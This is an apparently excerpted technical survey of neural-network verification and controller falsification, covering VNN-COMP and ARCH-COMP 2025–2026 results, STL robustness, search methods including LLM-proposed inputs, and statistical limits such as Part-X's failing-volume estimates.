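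Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 1,161 violations and 1,947 proofs. Its developers produced the code over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It received no penalties, which is good evidence that its reported violations are correct, because the organisers ran every submitted input through the network. The lack of penalties is less informative about its proofs, since it means only that no other tool submitted a valid counterexample to them.

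Alpha-beta-CROWN did not correctly solve 209 of the 3,373 instances. Of these, 190 come from five benchmarks of image classifiers: 77 from the vision transformers, 40 from CIFAR-100, 28 from CORA, 23 from TinyImageNet and 22 from a set chosen for its difficulty. Most of the unsolved instances therefore have inputs with hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Penalties were very uneven. NeuralSAT received 94, of which 86 came from safeNLP. It correctly solved 963 of that benchmark's 1,080 instances but ended with −3,270 points, because each penalty cancels the points from 15 correct answers. The competition counts a false "holds" together with a missing or invalid counterexample, even though a false "holds" can let an unsafe system through, while an invalid counterexample is easy to detect by running the network.

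### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

In the 2025 competition, some inputs violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them, a problem the organisers had not met before.

Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. This means that (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network's output is the result of many additions, which graphics processors and ordinary processors may perform in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter if the output is almost exactly on the threshold. Such outputs are common because attacks often stop as soon as they cross the threshold.

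Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition under two rules. Under the first, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when the organisers ran it. Under the second, it could fall short of a violation by up to 0.000001. More counterexamples counted under the second rule, and they contradicted more "holds" answers.

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported answers, zero tolerance | With a tolerance of 0.000001 |
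|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox's accepted proofs fell by 382, from 1,122 to 740, which accounts for the entire rise in its errors. Its "holds" answers are based on sampled outputs, so they fail whenever the true output range extends slightly beyond the observed one. Under zero tolerance, it had the third-most proofs in the competition, ahead of tools that compute guaranteed bounds.

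The second rule can also accept a "counterexample" to a true property, such as x = 0.5 for "y ≤ 0.5000005" on the tent network. So some of the 382 withdrawn proofs may have been correct. The change made NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place.

Besides treating near misses differently, the 2026 rules fix the version of the software that runs the network. This makes the verdicts reproducible within the competition, but someone who deploys the network on different hardware may still get a different output for a borderline input. Kaulen and colleagues suggest searching for counterexamples that remain valid across machines. An attack could find one by continuing past the threshold until the violation is larger than any plausible rounding error, if a violation that large exists.

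SobolBox gave only two incorrect answers in 2026, but it also claimed far fewer proofs, 204, and none at all on safeNLP.

### How the choice of problems shapes the results

The vision transformer benchmark includes only images for which 1,000 restarts of PGD found no counterexample and a simple bounding method could not prove that none exists. This filter removed the easy counterexamples, and in 2026 no tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 remaining images.

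ACT answered "holds" for all 200 properties and received full marks, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT may have found a better method for these networks, but it proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, where alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127, and it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Without a counterexample, the organisers had no grounds to penalise ACT here, even if its proofs were wrong. Marabou was in the same situation in 2023, and the designers warn that the filtered benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

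ACT's result also changed the other tools' scores, because the competition gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scales the rest. Alpha-beta-CROWN received 61.5 points for the vision transformers but would have received 100 if ACT had not entered. The order of the top two tools would have stayed the same.

The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark kept about 18% of instances with adversarial examples, partly to catch unsound tools. A verifier that answered "holds" for everything would be penalized for each of the 33 violations that other tools found. This makes the benchmark a better check on false proofs, although the retained counterexamples are easy to find. SoundnessBench adds harder-to-find counterexamples, but only on small artificial networks.

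The traffic sign classifiers pose a different obstacle because their sign activations give gradient attacks no useful gradient. Alpha-beta-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one. No tool proved any property. On these networks, how often a tool finds a violation depends heavily on how it handles missing gradients.

### Networks that nobody selected

Tool developers vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and several also propose benchmarks. The team behind alpha-beta-CROWN proposed or helped propose seven of the 24. Developers may also tune their tool's settings for each benchmark. So the results show what experts can achieve on problems they know about, and a user with a new network and default settings may do worse. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no such tuning, and the organisers want to reduce tuning in future.

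One benchmark allows a direct comparison of selected and unselected problems. Its designer trained six image classifiers with the certified training method MTL-IBP and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties (5%), and the timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks.

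He then chose ten properties from each network for the competition, including three on which the tool had timed out and three that had taken it more than 100 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 properties, leaving 37% unsolved. The tool thus appears to fail on either 5% or 37% of properties for the same six networks, depending mainly on who chose the properties and how long it could run. Neither rate applies to networks that developers trained without verification in mind.

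The share of violated properties depends equally on selection. In 2026, tools found violations in 61% of safeNLP instances, about 17% of CIFAR-100 instances and none of the vision transformer instances. Whether an attack saves time depends on this share, which a user cannot take from the competition's totals. A sample of the user's own properties would give a better estimate.

Network size also limits the conclusions. The vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. These transformers classify about 60% of unperturbed images correctly. The largest network, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 instances use it, and some of those allow changes to just one pixel.

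Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require tools to submit proofs that other software can check. Tools currently need to supply evidence only for "violated" answers. Under the proposed rule, ACT would have had to submit a proof for each of its 200 answers on the vision transformers.

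## Simulation studies: searching for failures of controllers

The verifiers in VNN-COMP check one pass through a network, but a controller works in a closed loop. It reads the state of a vehicle or machine (the *plant*), sends a command, and then reads the state that command helped to produce. Small errors can therefore build up. If a cruise controller holds the speed 0.1 metres per second too high, the car is 10 metres too far forward after 100 seconds.

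Proving a property of a control loop requires equations for the plant, the system being controlled. Engineers often have only a program that simulates the plant, typically a model in Simulink, a common tool for designing control systems. Such a model can contain switches, lookup tables and compiled code, and it may provide no gradients. Simulation-based falsification only requires running the model. It treats the controller and the plant together as a black box and searches for an input signal, such as a sequence of throttle and brake positions, that makes the simulated run violate a requirement.

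### Scoring a simulated run

The search needs to know how close each run came to failing. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds requirements out of simple comparisons, logical connectives and time windows, and gives each run a number called its *robustness*. A positive number means that the run satisfies the requirement, a negative number means that it violates it, and the size is the margin. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) set out the standard rules, which amount to the following:

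| Part of the requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed < 120, at one moment | 120 − speed |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| A at every moment in a time window | the minimum over the window |
| A at some moment in a time window | the maximum over the window |

For "speed < 120 for 20 s", the robustness is 120 minus the peak speed over the first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 114 has a robustness of +6, while one that peaks at 121 has a robustness of −1 and is a counterexample. A speed of 130 at 21 seconds would not affect the robustness.

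Because the rules take minimums and maximums, a single moment usually determines the score. The score can also be flat, as with requirements about gears. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness of such a requirement takes only a few values, and most small changes in the throttle don't affect it.

### The search loop

A falsification tool usually repeats four steps:

1. Describe the input signal by a short list of numbers and choose values for them.
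2. Simulate the system with that input.
3. Compute the robustness of the run. If it is negative, stop and report the input.
4. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose new values, and continue until the budget of simulations runs out.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a car with an automatic transmission. They specify the throttle at seven evenly spaced points over 50 seconds and the brake at three, and interpolate between them. Full throttle at the first three points, with no braking, gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and a robustness of about +0.4. Full throttle at all seven points gives a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness of about −0.2, which is negative and therefore a counterexample.

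The first step limits what the search can find. With brake values 25 seconds apart, for example, no input can contain a two-second tap on the brake. If only such a tap causes a failure, the search will miss that failure no matter how many simulations it runs.

### ARCH-COMP and the random baseline

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that test and verify control systems, compares these searches on shared models. Eight tools took part in 2026 (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). Each team ran its tool for ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial, and submitted the inputs it found. One organiser then checked them independently. The falsification rate is the number of trials, out of ten, in which the tool found a counterexample.

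The competition has two versions. In instance 1, each team chooses how to describe the input signals, within broad limits. Instance 2 fixes the format, usually to a signal that stays constant for a set number of seconds and then jumps.

The report includes results for uniform random search, which ignores all earlier scores. Of the 18 requirements with results in instance 1, random search broke 12 in every trial, four in some trials and two in none. It broke AT2, which requires the engine to stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for 10 seconds, after an average of 7.6 simulations. It never broke AT1, the speed requirement above, in ten trials of 1,500 simulations.

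AT1 is hard for random search because even full throttle barely exceeds the limit, so the failures lie in a small corner of the input space. In the ten-number description, three throttle values and two brake values largely determine the first 20 seconds. If each of these five values had to lie in the best tenth of its range, one random input in 100,000 would be a counterexample, and a trial of 1,500 inputs would find one about 1.5% of the time.

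The input format can matter as much as the search method. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With the input format of instance 1, random search found a violation in one of ten trials, after 923 simulations. With the format of instance 2, it found a violation in all ten trials, after an average of 20.5 simulations.

### Optimisers that learn from the scores

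*Simulated annealing* and *CMA-ES* use the results of earlier runs to choose new inputs, unlike random search, and neither needs gradients. Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current input and keeps the change if robustness falls. It also sometimes keeps a change that raises robustness, less often as the search goes on, so that it can leave a local minimum. CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs from a Gaussian distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest robustness. This helps when several input values have to change together.

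ATheNA, one of the eight tools, combines annealing with hints from engineers by scoring inputs with a weighted average of the STL robustness and a handwritten function. For AT1, this function sensibly rewarded a high throttle and a low brake, but ATheNA still failed in all ten trials of both instances. Its team wrote the hints by reverse-engineering the models, so its successes depend on more knowledge than most of the other tools used.

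*Bayesian optimisation* is meant for slow simulations. It fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then simulates an input whose predicted robustness is low or very uncertain. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) points out that Bayesian optimisation scales poorly with the number of input values, which limits how finely one can describe the input signal.

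ConBO-LS, the Bayesian method in a tool called Ψ-TaLiRo, begins with 100 sampled inputs. Many requirements break during that phase, so those results reveal little about the statistical model. On AT2 in instance 1, ConBO-LS needed 9.7 simulations on average, slightly more than random search. It also had a handicap, since it shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, while the other tools could spend 1,500 on each. (Ψ-TaLiRo's second method, Part-X, also puts confidence bounds on how much of the input space fails.)

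### Requirements that mix different scales

AT6a requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of the scores for "not A" and B. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,500 and the car reaches 38. Then "not A" scores +500, B scores −3, and the whole requirement scores +500. Changing the car's speed by a few units leaves the score at 500, so the score can't guide the search on speed until the engine's peak is close to 3,000.

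ForeSee, designed to address this problem, treats the requirement as a tree whose leaves are the simple comparisons and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which part to work on. CMA-ES then lowers the robustness of that part, while the other parts count only as true or false. Branches that have produced good results get more simulations, but the search still tries the others occasionally.

In instance 2, ForeSee falsified AT6a and its two variants, AT6b and AT6c, after averages of 108, 252 and 149 simulations, while random search needed 157, 472 and 327. On the combination of all three, ForeSee needed slightly more simulations than random search (163 against 149). These differences are modest for ten trials, and ForeSee also differs from random search in ways other than its treatment of scale.

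### Learning a model of the system

Some Simulink models take hours to simulate once. ARIsTEO reduces the number of these runs with a *surrogate*, a fast approximation that it learns from recorded inputs and outputs. It searches the surrogate for a failure and tries the failing input on the original model. If the original model does not fail, ARIsTEO adds the new run to its data, refits the surrogate and searches again. The loop resembles CEGAR, but it cannot prove that a requirement holds.

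In the competition, ARIsTEO's surrogate predicted each output as a weighted sum of a few recent outputs and inputs. This linear formula cannot easily represent a change of gear, which may be why ARIsTEO falsified AT6b in only four of ten trials in instance 2, while random search succeeded in all ten. FlexiFal instead uses a decision tree that predicts robustness directly from the input values.

FReaK, which took part in ARCH-COMP in 2025 but not in 2026, transforms the system's variables so that a linear model fits them better. It then computes the states this model can reach and solves an optimisation problem to find the model's least robust run. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that FReaK broke AT1 in all ten trials of instance 1, after an average of 4.8 simulations. Kötz and colleagues object that a non-linear system may have no finite set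 of transformed variables that makes the linear model exact.

Kötz and colleagues' tool, FalConN, trains a neural network to predict how fast the system's state changes, then looks for a compact formula that matches the network. An optimal control solver finds the input with the lowest robustness according to the formula. If that input does not make the real system fail, FalConN adds the run to its data and retrains the network from scratch. They report that it needs orders of magnitude fewer runs than methods that optimise without modelling the dynamics, but this comparison leaves out the time spent on training and solving.

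FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine from simulations and searches it for violations with a model checker. For the transmission, it allows three throttle positions (0, 50 and 100) and two brake positions (0 and 325), and changes them every two seconds. Ten steps still give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible inputs, so FalCAuN simulates only some of them and builds a machine that reproduces the results. It can use the same machine for several requirements, which saves simulations when there are many to check. The allowed inputs include full throttle with no brake, and FalCAuN's reported results include a violation of AT1 in all ten trials of instance 1, after 448 simulations on average.

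### Choosing the input during the run

The methods above fix the whole input signal before the simulation starts. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to choose the input step by step, after observing the system's latest output. At each step, the network receives a reward of e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the current robustness. A robustness of +2 gives −0.86 and a robustness of −1 gives +1.72. The reward never falls below −1, however safe the step, but grows quickly as a violation gets worse.

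Akazaki and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, A3C and DDQN, with simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method (which repeatedly fits a sampling distribution to its best inputs). Each algorithm had 20 runs of up to 200 simulations on each of nine properties of the transmission. On a plain speed limit, DDQN found a violation in every run and A3C in 65% of runs, while the two older methods never found one. But on a property about staying in first gear, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 85% of runs, A3C in 75% and DDQN in 10%. The researchers attribute this result to the discrete gears and DDQN's tendency to choose extreme inputs.

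CRLFal, new in 2026, refines the reward. A separate monitor calculates how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, and the network receives that value at each step. CRLFal ran only in instance 2, on the transmission and a model of five cars following one another, with a budget of just 100 simulations per trial. It found a violation of AT1 in all ten trials, after an average of 30.7 simulations.

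### Language models that propose inputs

GLLMPro, another newcomer, sends GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier attempts. GPT-5 returns up to eight candidates at a time, and GLLMPro simulates them after discarding duplicates and invalid inputs. A numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation, whereas a language model can use the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" to guess that full throttle would exceed a speed limit. In instance 2, GLLMPro's first simulation violated AT1 in all ten trials.

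Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, which asks an LLM for one input at a time. The prompt lists the robustness of recent runs, along with output values and the moment that determined the score, such as "speed = 119.6 at 20 seconds". They tested the tool on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, in instance 1, with a limit of 100 simulations per trial. It matched or beat every competition tool on 14 of them.

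They also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered, using a smaller model, GPT-5-nano. With only numbered inputs and scores, the model found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten trials, after an average of 25.2 simulations. With the names and the requirement added, it succeeded in all ten, after an average of 1.4 simulations. But on CC5, a requirement about the gaps between the five cars, the numbers-only prompt did best, succeeding in ten trials, compared with five for the prompt with names and seven for the full prompt.

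The first simulation violated another requirement, NNx, in every trial, with or without names, so knowledge of physics can't explain that result. The transmission benchmark has also been public for over a decade, so the language models may have seen it, or solutions to it, in training.

Running fewer simulations does not always save time. With the stronger model, GPT-5-mini, each round on the transmission took 81.8 seconds on average. Random search needs 7.6 simulations to falsify AT2, and the language model needs one. If the language model accounts for nearly all of the 81.8 seconds, it is faster than random search only when a simulation takes longer than about 12 seconds.

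### The tools against random search

Instance 2 allows the fairest comparison because every tool must use the same input format. The table lists the falsification rate for seven of its requirements and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in successful trials.

| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (car speed) | 0 | 5 (1,131.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (30.7) | 10 (1) |
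| AT2 (engine speed) | 10 (18.8) | 10 (13.7) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (20.7) | 10 (1) |
| AT51 (first gear) | 10 (20.5) | 10 (10.1) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (36.4) |
| AT6b (engine and car speed) | 10 (472.2) | 6 (782.2) | 10 (252.4) | 10 (53.3) | 9 (316.7) |
| CC2 (gap between two cars) | 10 (12.4) | 10 (14.8) | 0 | 10 (4.2) | 10 (1.1) |
| CC5 (two gaps) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (32.2) | 10 (52.2) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (250.9) |
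| Pacemaker (number of paces) | 6 (575.8) | 10 (201.0) | 0 | not run | 10 (4.8) |

The specialised tools are most useful where failures are rare, as in AT1. On easy requirements, random search is often as good, and a method aimed at one weakness can do much worse. ForeSee found no failure of CC2 in ten trials, although random search needed only about 12 simulations to find one. GLLMPro did very well when the physical meaning suggested an extreme input, but was slower than random search on AT51 and less reliable on CC5. An engineer could reasonably start with a few dozen random simulations and try other methods if none of them fails.

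The averages in brackets leave out failed trials, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. On one requirement for a neural controller in instance 1, ARIsTEO found a counterexample in three of ten trials, after an average of 25 simulations, while random search found one in all ten, after an average of 38.6. If ARIsTEO's seven failed trials each used the full 1,500 simulations, it averaged about 3,525 simulations per counterexample.

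### Neural networks in the loop

That neural controller holds a magnet at a reference position, which the search can vary between 1 and 3. If the magnet is further from the reference than a tolerance of 0.005 + β × the reference, it must return to within that tolerance in 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. At a reference of 2, the tolerance is 0.065 for the standard β = 0.03 and 0.085 for β = 0.04. The larger tolerance makes the requirement easier to satisfy, so violations are harder to find.

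The change in β had a large effect in instance 1. For β = 0.03, random search, ForeSee, ATheNA and ConBO-LS succeeded in every trial, after averages of 38.6, 72.9, 198.3 and 366.9 simulations respectively. For β = 0.04, ForeSee succeeded in nine of ten trials, after an average of 326.1 simulations, while ATheNA, ConBO-LS and ARIsTEO failed in every trial. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also list random search as failing for β = 0.04, but Khandait and colleagues state in their 2025 report that nobody ran it on this requirement in instance 1. In 2025, FReaK broke the requirement in all ten trials, after an average of 30.9 simulations, and LLM-Falsifier never broke it within its limit of 100.

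In instance 2, the reference signal has three constant segments, so the search is over only three numbers. A budget of 1,500 simulations would be enough to try every combination of 11 values for each. For β = 0.04, ForeSee still succeeded in only five of ten trials and ConBO-LS in none. GLLMPro succeeded in all ten, after an average of 170.1 simulations.

A third requirement for the magnet, NNx, limits the reference to between 1.95 and 2.05 and specifies how the position must rise and settle during the first 3 seconds. In instance 1, ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ForeSee and ConBO-LS found no violation in 2026. FReaK had found one in every trial in 2025, and LLM-Falsifier needed only one simulation to find one.

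The other neural controller is a recurrent network (one with internal memory) that regulates a steam condenser. The search can vary one input between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. In 2026, ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo searched for violations of this requirement in instance 1, and none found one in any trial. LLM-Falsifier also failed to find one.

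The requirement is nevertheless false, since FReaK found a violation in all ten trials in 2025, after an average of 45.1 simulations. Five other tools could thus use up to 75,000 simulations without finding an existing failure. However, teams choose their own input format in instance 1, so FReaK's failing inputs may lie outside the sets that some of the other tools searched. FalCAuN, for instance, used only the values 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01.

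The competition also has five synthetic models, created by a program that trains recurrent networks on runs that satisfy a given requirement. In 2025 and 2026, no tool found a run of the second model, SB2, that violates its requirement. SB2 may always satisfy the requirement, or violations may be very rare. The competition does not use a proof tool that could determine which is the case.

### Counterexamples that failed validation

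A reported counterexample is useful only if someone else can reproduce it. The organisers check that the input stays within its allowed range, that the run violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. Some results failed these checks.

FalCAuN checks the output only at sampled times. Suppose the gap between two cars must reach 15 at some point, and the sampled values are 14.8 and 14.9. FalCAuN reports a violation, but the gap may have reached 15.2 between the samples. The organisers had expected some errors of this kind.

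Rounding caused a different problem for a fuel controller whose throttle must stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs met that limit, but some were so close to it that they were rounded to exactly 61.2 in the results file. The validator correctly rejected these rounded inputs.

For the magnet controller, the error seems to be in the validator. It rejected several counterexamples from ARIsTEO and ATheNA that the organisers inspected by hand in 2025 and found correct. The validator's developer had left the competition, and nobody had time to find the cause. In 2026, the validator still did not confirm such results. It also did not support the synthetic models or a model of an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, although the organisers had validated some counterexamples for the synthetic models in 2025.

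Khandait and colleagues named no winner in 2026. No tool was consistently better than all the others, and many did not run on every requirement or with both input formats. Some teams tuned their tools separately for each problem, and the simulation counts do not include the time this took. The teams also used different computers and versions of Simulink, and Ψ-TaLiRo's results came from the previous year. The organisers advise engineers to choose a tool according to their own needs.

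### Proving that the loop is safe

A separate ARCH-COMP category covers tools that try to prove properties of neural controllers in a closed loop. These tools need equations for the plant. Starting from a box of initial states, they compute, one control period at a time, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If that set contains no unsafe state, the requirement holds for the whole box.

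In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe four such tools and 12 benchmarks. The networks in the following benchmarks are small:

| Benchmark | Neural controller | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 nodes | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front brakes |
| Cart with a rotating weight (two of its three controllers) | 3 hidden layers of 20 nodes | Reach a target region within 5 seconds |
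| Unicycle model of a car | 1 hidden layer of 500 nodes | Reach a target region within 10 seconds |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 nodes | Avoid a near collision between two aircraft |

The sets of starting states can be small too. The unicycle, for example, starts within a square with sides of 0.05 units. Small sets help because each step overestimates the set of reachable states, and these errors compound. The cruise controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so 5 seconds take 50 steps. If each step made the computed set 5% wider than it should be, the final set would be more than 11 times too wide and might include an unsafe state that the car can never reach. CROWN-Reach, which extends the methods of alpha-beta-CROWN to closed loops, therefore splits the starting box into smaller ones when its bounds are too loose.

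These tools also look for failures. CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the requirement. If a run does violate it, CORA repeats that run with guaranteed bounds, because numerical error in an ordinary simulation could produce a false violation. JuliaReach likewise picks one starting point and computes guaranteed bounds on the run from it.

Like a certificate, such a proof applies only to the mathematical model of the system. The benchmarks specify controllers that hold each command constant until the next control period. Immrax, the fourth tool, instead models the controller as reacting continuously, so its proofs may not apply to a controller that updates only ten times a second.

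## Statistical evidence: what follows when a search finds nothing

In 2026, five tools searched the steam condenser model for a violation and found none. An engineer could draw any of three conclusions from that result:

- No counterexample exists.
- Counterexamples are rare among inputs from a stated distribution.
- These tools did not find a counterexample within their budgets.

The last conclusion only restates the test record, so it needs no assumptions. The claim that no counterexample exists needs a proof, and for the condenser that claim was false, since FReaK had found violations the year before. Statistics can support the claim that counterexamples are rare, but only if the testers know how they chose their inputs.

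### The limit from independent random tests

Suppose each test uses a random input from a fixed distribution, independent of all the others, and let p be the probability that such an input fails. Then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely, so one can rule out every p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

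p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. After 1,500 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.2%. If the true probability were higher, fewer than 5% of test campaigns of this size would find no failures.

The property can still be false when a search finds no counterexamples. If a thousand random points on the tent network all miss the counterexamples to "y ≤ 0.499", the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. This limit is correct, because 0.2% of inputs fail.

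Testers need about three million tests without a failure to support the claim that the failure probability is below one in a million. If each test takes an hour to simulate, one computer would need about 340 years to run them.

### Adaptive searches and different inputs

The calculation doesn't work for a search that uses earlier results to choose new inputs, because its tests are not independent draws. The three-node network from the discussion of attacks violates "y ≤ 0.6" for every x above about 0.971, which is 2.9% of the range. If PGD with steps of 0.2 starts below 0.9, it stays near the peak at 0.5, where the property holds. Treating 1,500 of these steps as independent tests would give an upper limit of 0.2% on the violating share, less than a tenth of the true value.

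Random restarts are independent, so the formula applies to them. If 1,000 restarts fail, the probability that another restart of the same attack succeeds is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that attack's success rate, and the share of inputs that violate the property could be much larger.

The limit applies only to the input distribution used in testing. The car violates AT1, its speed requirement, near full throttle with no braking. Uniformly random pedal positions rarely stay there for long, but a driver in a hurry may keep them there. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most k times the limit. With k = 100, a limit of 0.02% becomes 2%. Without a bound on how much the distribution can shift, the tests give no limit on the failure probability in use.

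### How Part-X estimates the failing volume

Search tools find failures quickly because they don't sample uniformly, but this also makes an unsuccessful search hard to interpret. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that searches for failures and also estimates the *failing volume*, the share of the input space on which STL robustness is zero or negative. This share equals the probability that a uniformly random input fails.

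Part-X predicts robustness with Gaussian processes, statistical models that assume similar robustness at nearby inputs. The standard deviation of a prediction grows with distance from the tested inputs. Part-X repeats these steps:

1. Test some inputs in each undecided region. Spread some of them out, and choose others by Bayesian optimisation.
2. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each region.
3. Estimate the lowest and highest plausible robustness in the region, about two standard deviations from the predictions. If both are positive, label the region "satisfying". If both are negative, label it "violating". Otherwise, cut it in two.

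For example, a region whose lowest prediction is +3 with a standard deviation of 1 has a lowest plausible robustness of about +1, so Part-X labels it "satisfying". If the standard deviation were 2, the lowest plausible robustness would be about −0.9, and Part-X would split the region. Part-X continues to run some tests in labelled regions and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. It stops when it has used its budget, or when every region is either labelled or too small to split.

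Using separate models helps when robustness changes abruptly, for instance at a gear change. Pedrielli and colleagues write that the robustness function only has to be locally continuous, but their proofs also require it to be bounded and smooth within regions, and they treat the Gaussian process's parameters as known. They also assume that the first samples produce a model that passes cross-validation, a test of its predictions on points left out of the fit.

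A continuous function can still have a narrow spike between two tests. The tent network's weights limit its slope, but Part-X has to use the test results to estimate how fast robustness can change. If those results appear to vary smoothly, Part-X can assign high confidence to its estimate and still miss a narrow failing region.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 whose collision avoidance system must keep it above the ground for 15 seconds. The search varied three starting angles. At each starting altitude, they ran Part-X 50 times with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with 250,000 uniformly random simulations. At 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated a failing volume of 0.069%, and random sampling estimated 0.068%. At 2,338.4 feet, random sampling found no crash, but Part-X found a crash in 4 of its 50 runs.

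At 2,350 feet, neither method found a crash. For the random samples, the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of 0.0012% on the probability of a crash. Part-X's upper limit was 250 times lower, but this extra precision depends on the Gaussian processes being right. Pedrielli and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the lower limit was zero, and they let the engineer decide whether the risk is tolerable.

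They also describe the failing volume as the probability that a failing input exists, but the two are different. At 2,300 feet, failing inputs certainly exist, even though the failing volume is only 0.069%.

### Part-X in the competition

Part-X was the only method in ARCH-COMP 2026 that gave bounds on the failing volume. On AT1 in instance 1, it found a violation in all ten trials, while random search found none. Khandait and colleagues do not state which input format random search used in that instance, so the format might explain the difference. But the result was the same in instance 2, where the format is fixed.

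The table compares the two methods in instance 2. The failure rates for random search follow from the published averages, assuming that each unsuccessful trial used all 1,500 simulations.

| Requirement | Random search: trials with a violation | Random search: inputs that failed | Part-X: trials with a violation | Part-X: 95% limits on failing volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (car speed) | 0 | 0 of 15,000 | 10 | 0 to 0.056% |
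| AT52 (second gear) | 10 | 1.3% | 10 | 0 to 0 |
| AT6b (engine and car speed) | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 3.4% to 19.7% |
| CC4 (gap between two cars) | 0 | 0 of 15,000 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| CC5 (two gaps) | 10 | 2.7% | 10 | 20.9% to 59.0% |
| CCx (all four gaps) | 6 | 0.07% | 10 | 0 to 0 |

The inputs that cause a real failure can occupy a tiny volume, or none at all. The tent network violates "y < 0.5" only at the single point x = 0.5, which has no width. Random sampling has practically no chance of hitting that point, but an attack that follows the slope can reach it. Small failure regions also explain how Part-X could falsify AT1 in every trial even though, by the 3/n limit, fewer than 0.02% of random inputs fail.

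Both limits for CCx are 0.00 in both instances, even though Part-X found violations in nine of ten trials in instance 1 and in all ten in instance 2. Random search also found violations, in about one of every 1,400 inputs in instance 2, so the volume of violating inputs is not zero. Rounding can't explain the zeros, because the same results include limits as small as 0.0027%. Random inputs fail more often for AT52, at one in 74.

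Pedrielli and colleagues computed the limits for the F-16 from the spread of the estimates across repeated runs, which measures how much the runs disagree but doesn't reveal an error they all share. This may explain the competition's limits. If they were computed the same way, and the Gaussian processes predicted positive robustness almost everywhere in every trial, all the estimates would be zero and so would both limits.

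The estimate for CC5 seems far too high. If even 20.9% of inputs failed, random search would need about five simulations on average to find a failure, but it needed 37. The five-car model has 40 input numbers in instance 2, whereas the F-16 tests had three. Halving each of the 40 ranges would create about a trillion regions, but Part-X had at most 2,000 simulations. Its estimates therefore depend almost entirely on what the Gaussian processes predict for untested inputs.

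The theorem behind Part-X gives a much weaker guarantee than these limits suggest. For a region with n tests, the error rate it allows at 95% confidence is at least (ln 20 + 2 ln n + 1)/n, which is 28% for 40 tests.

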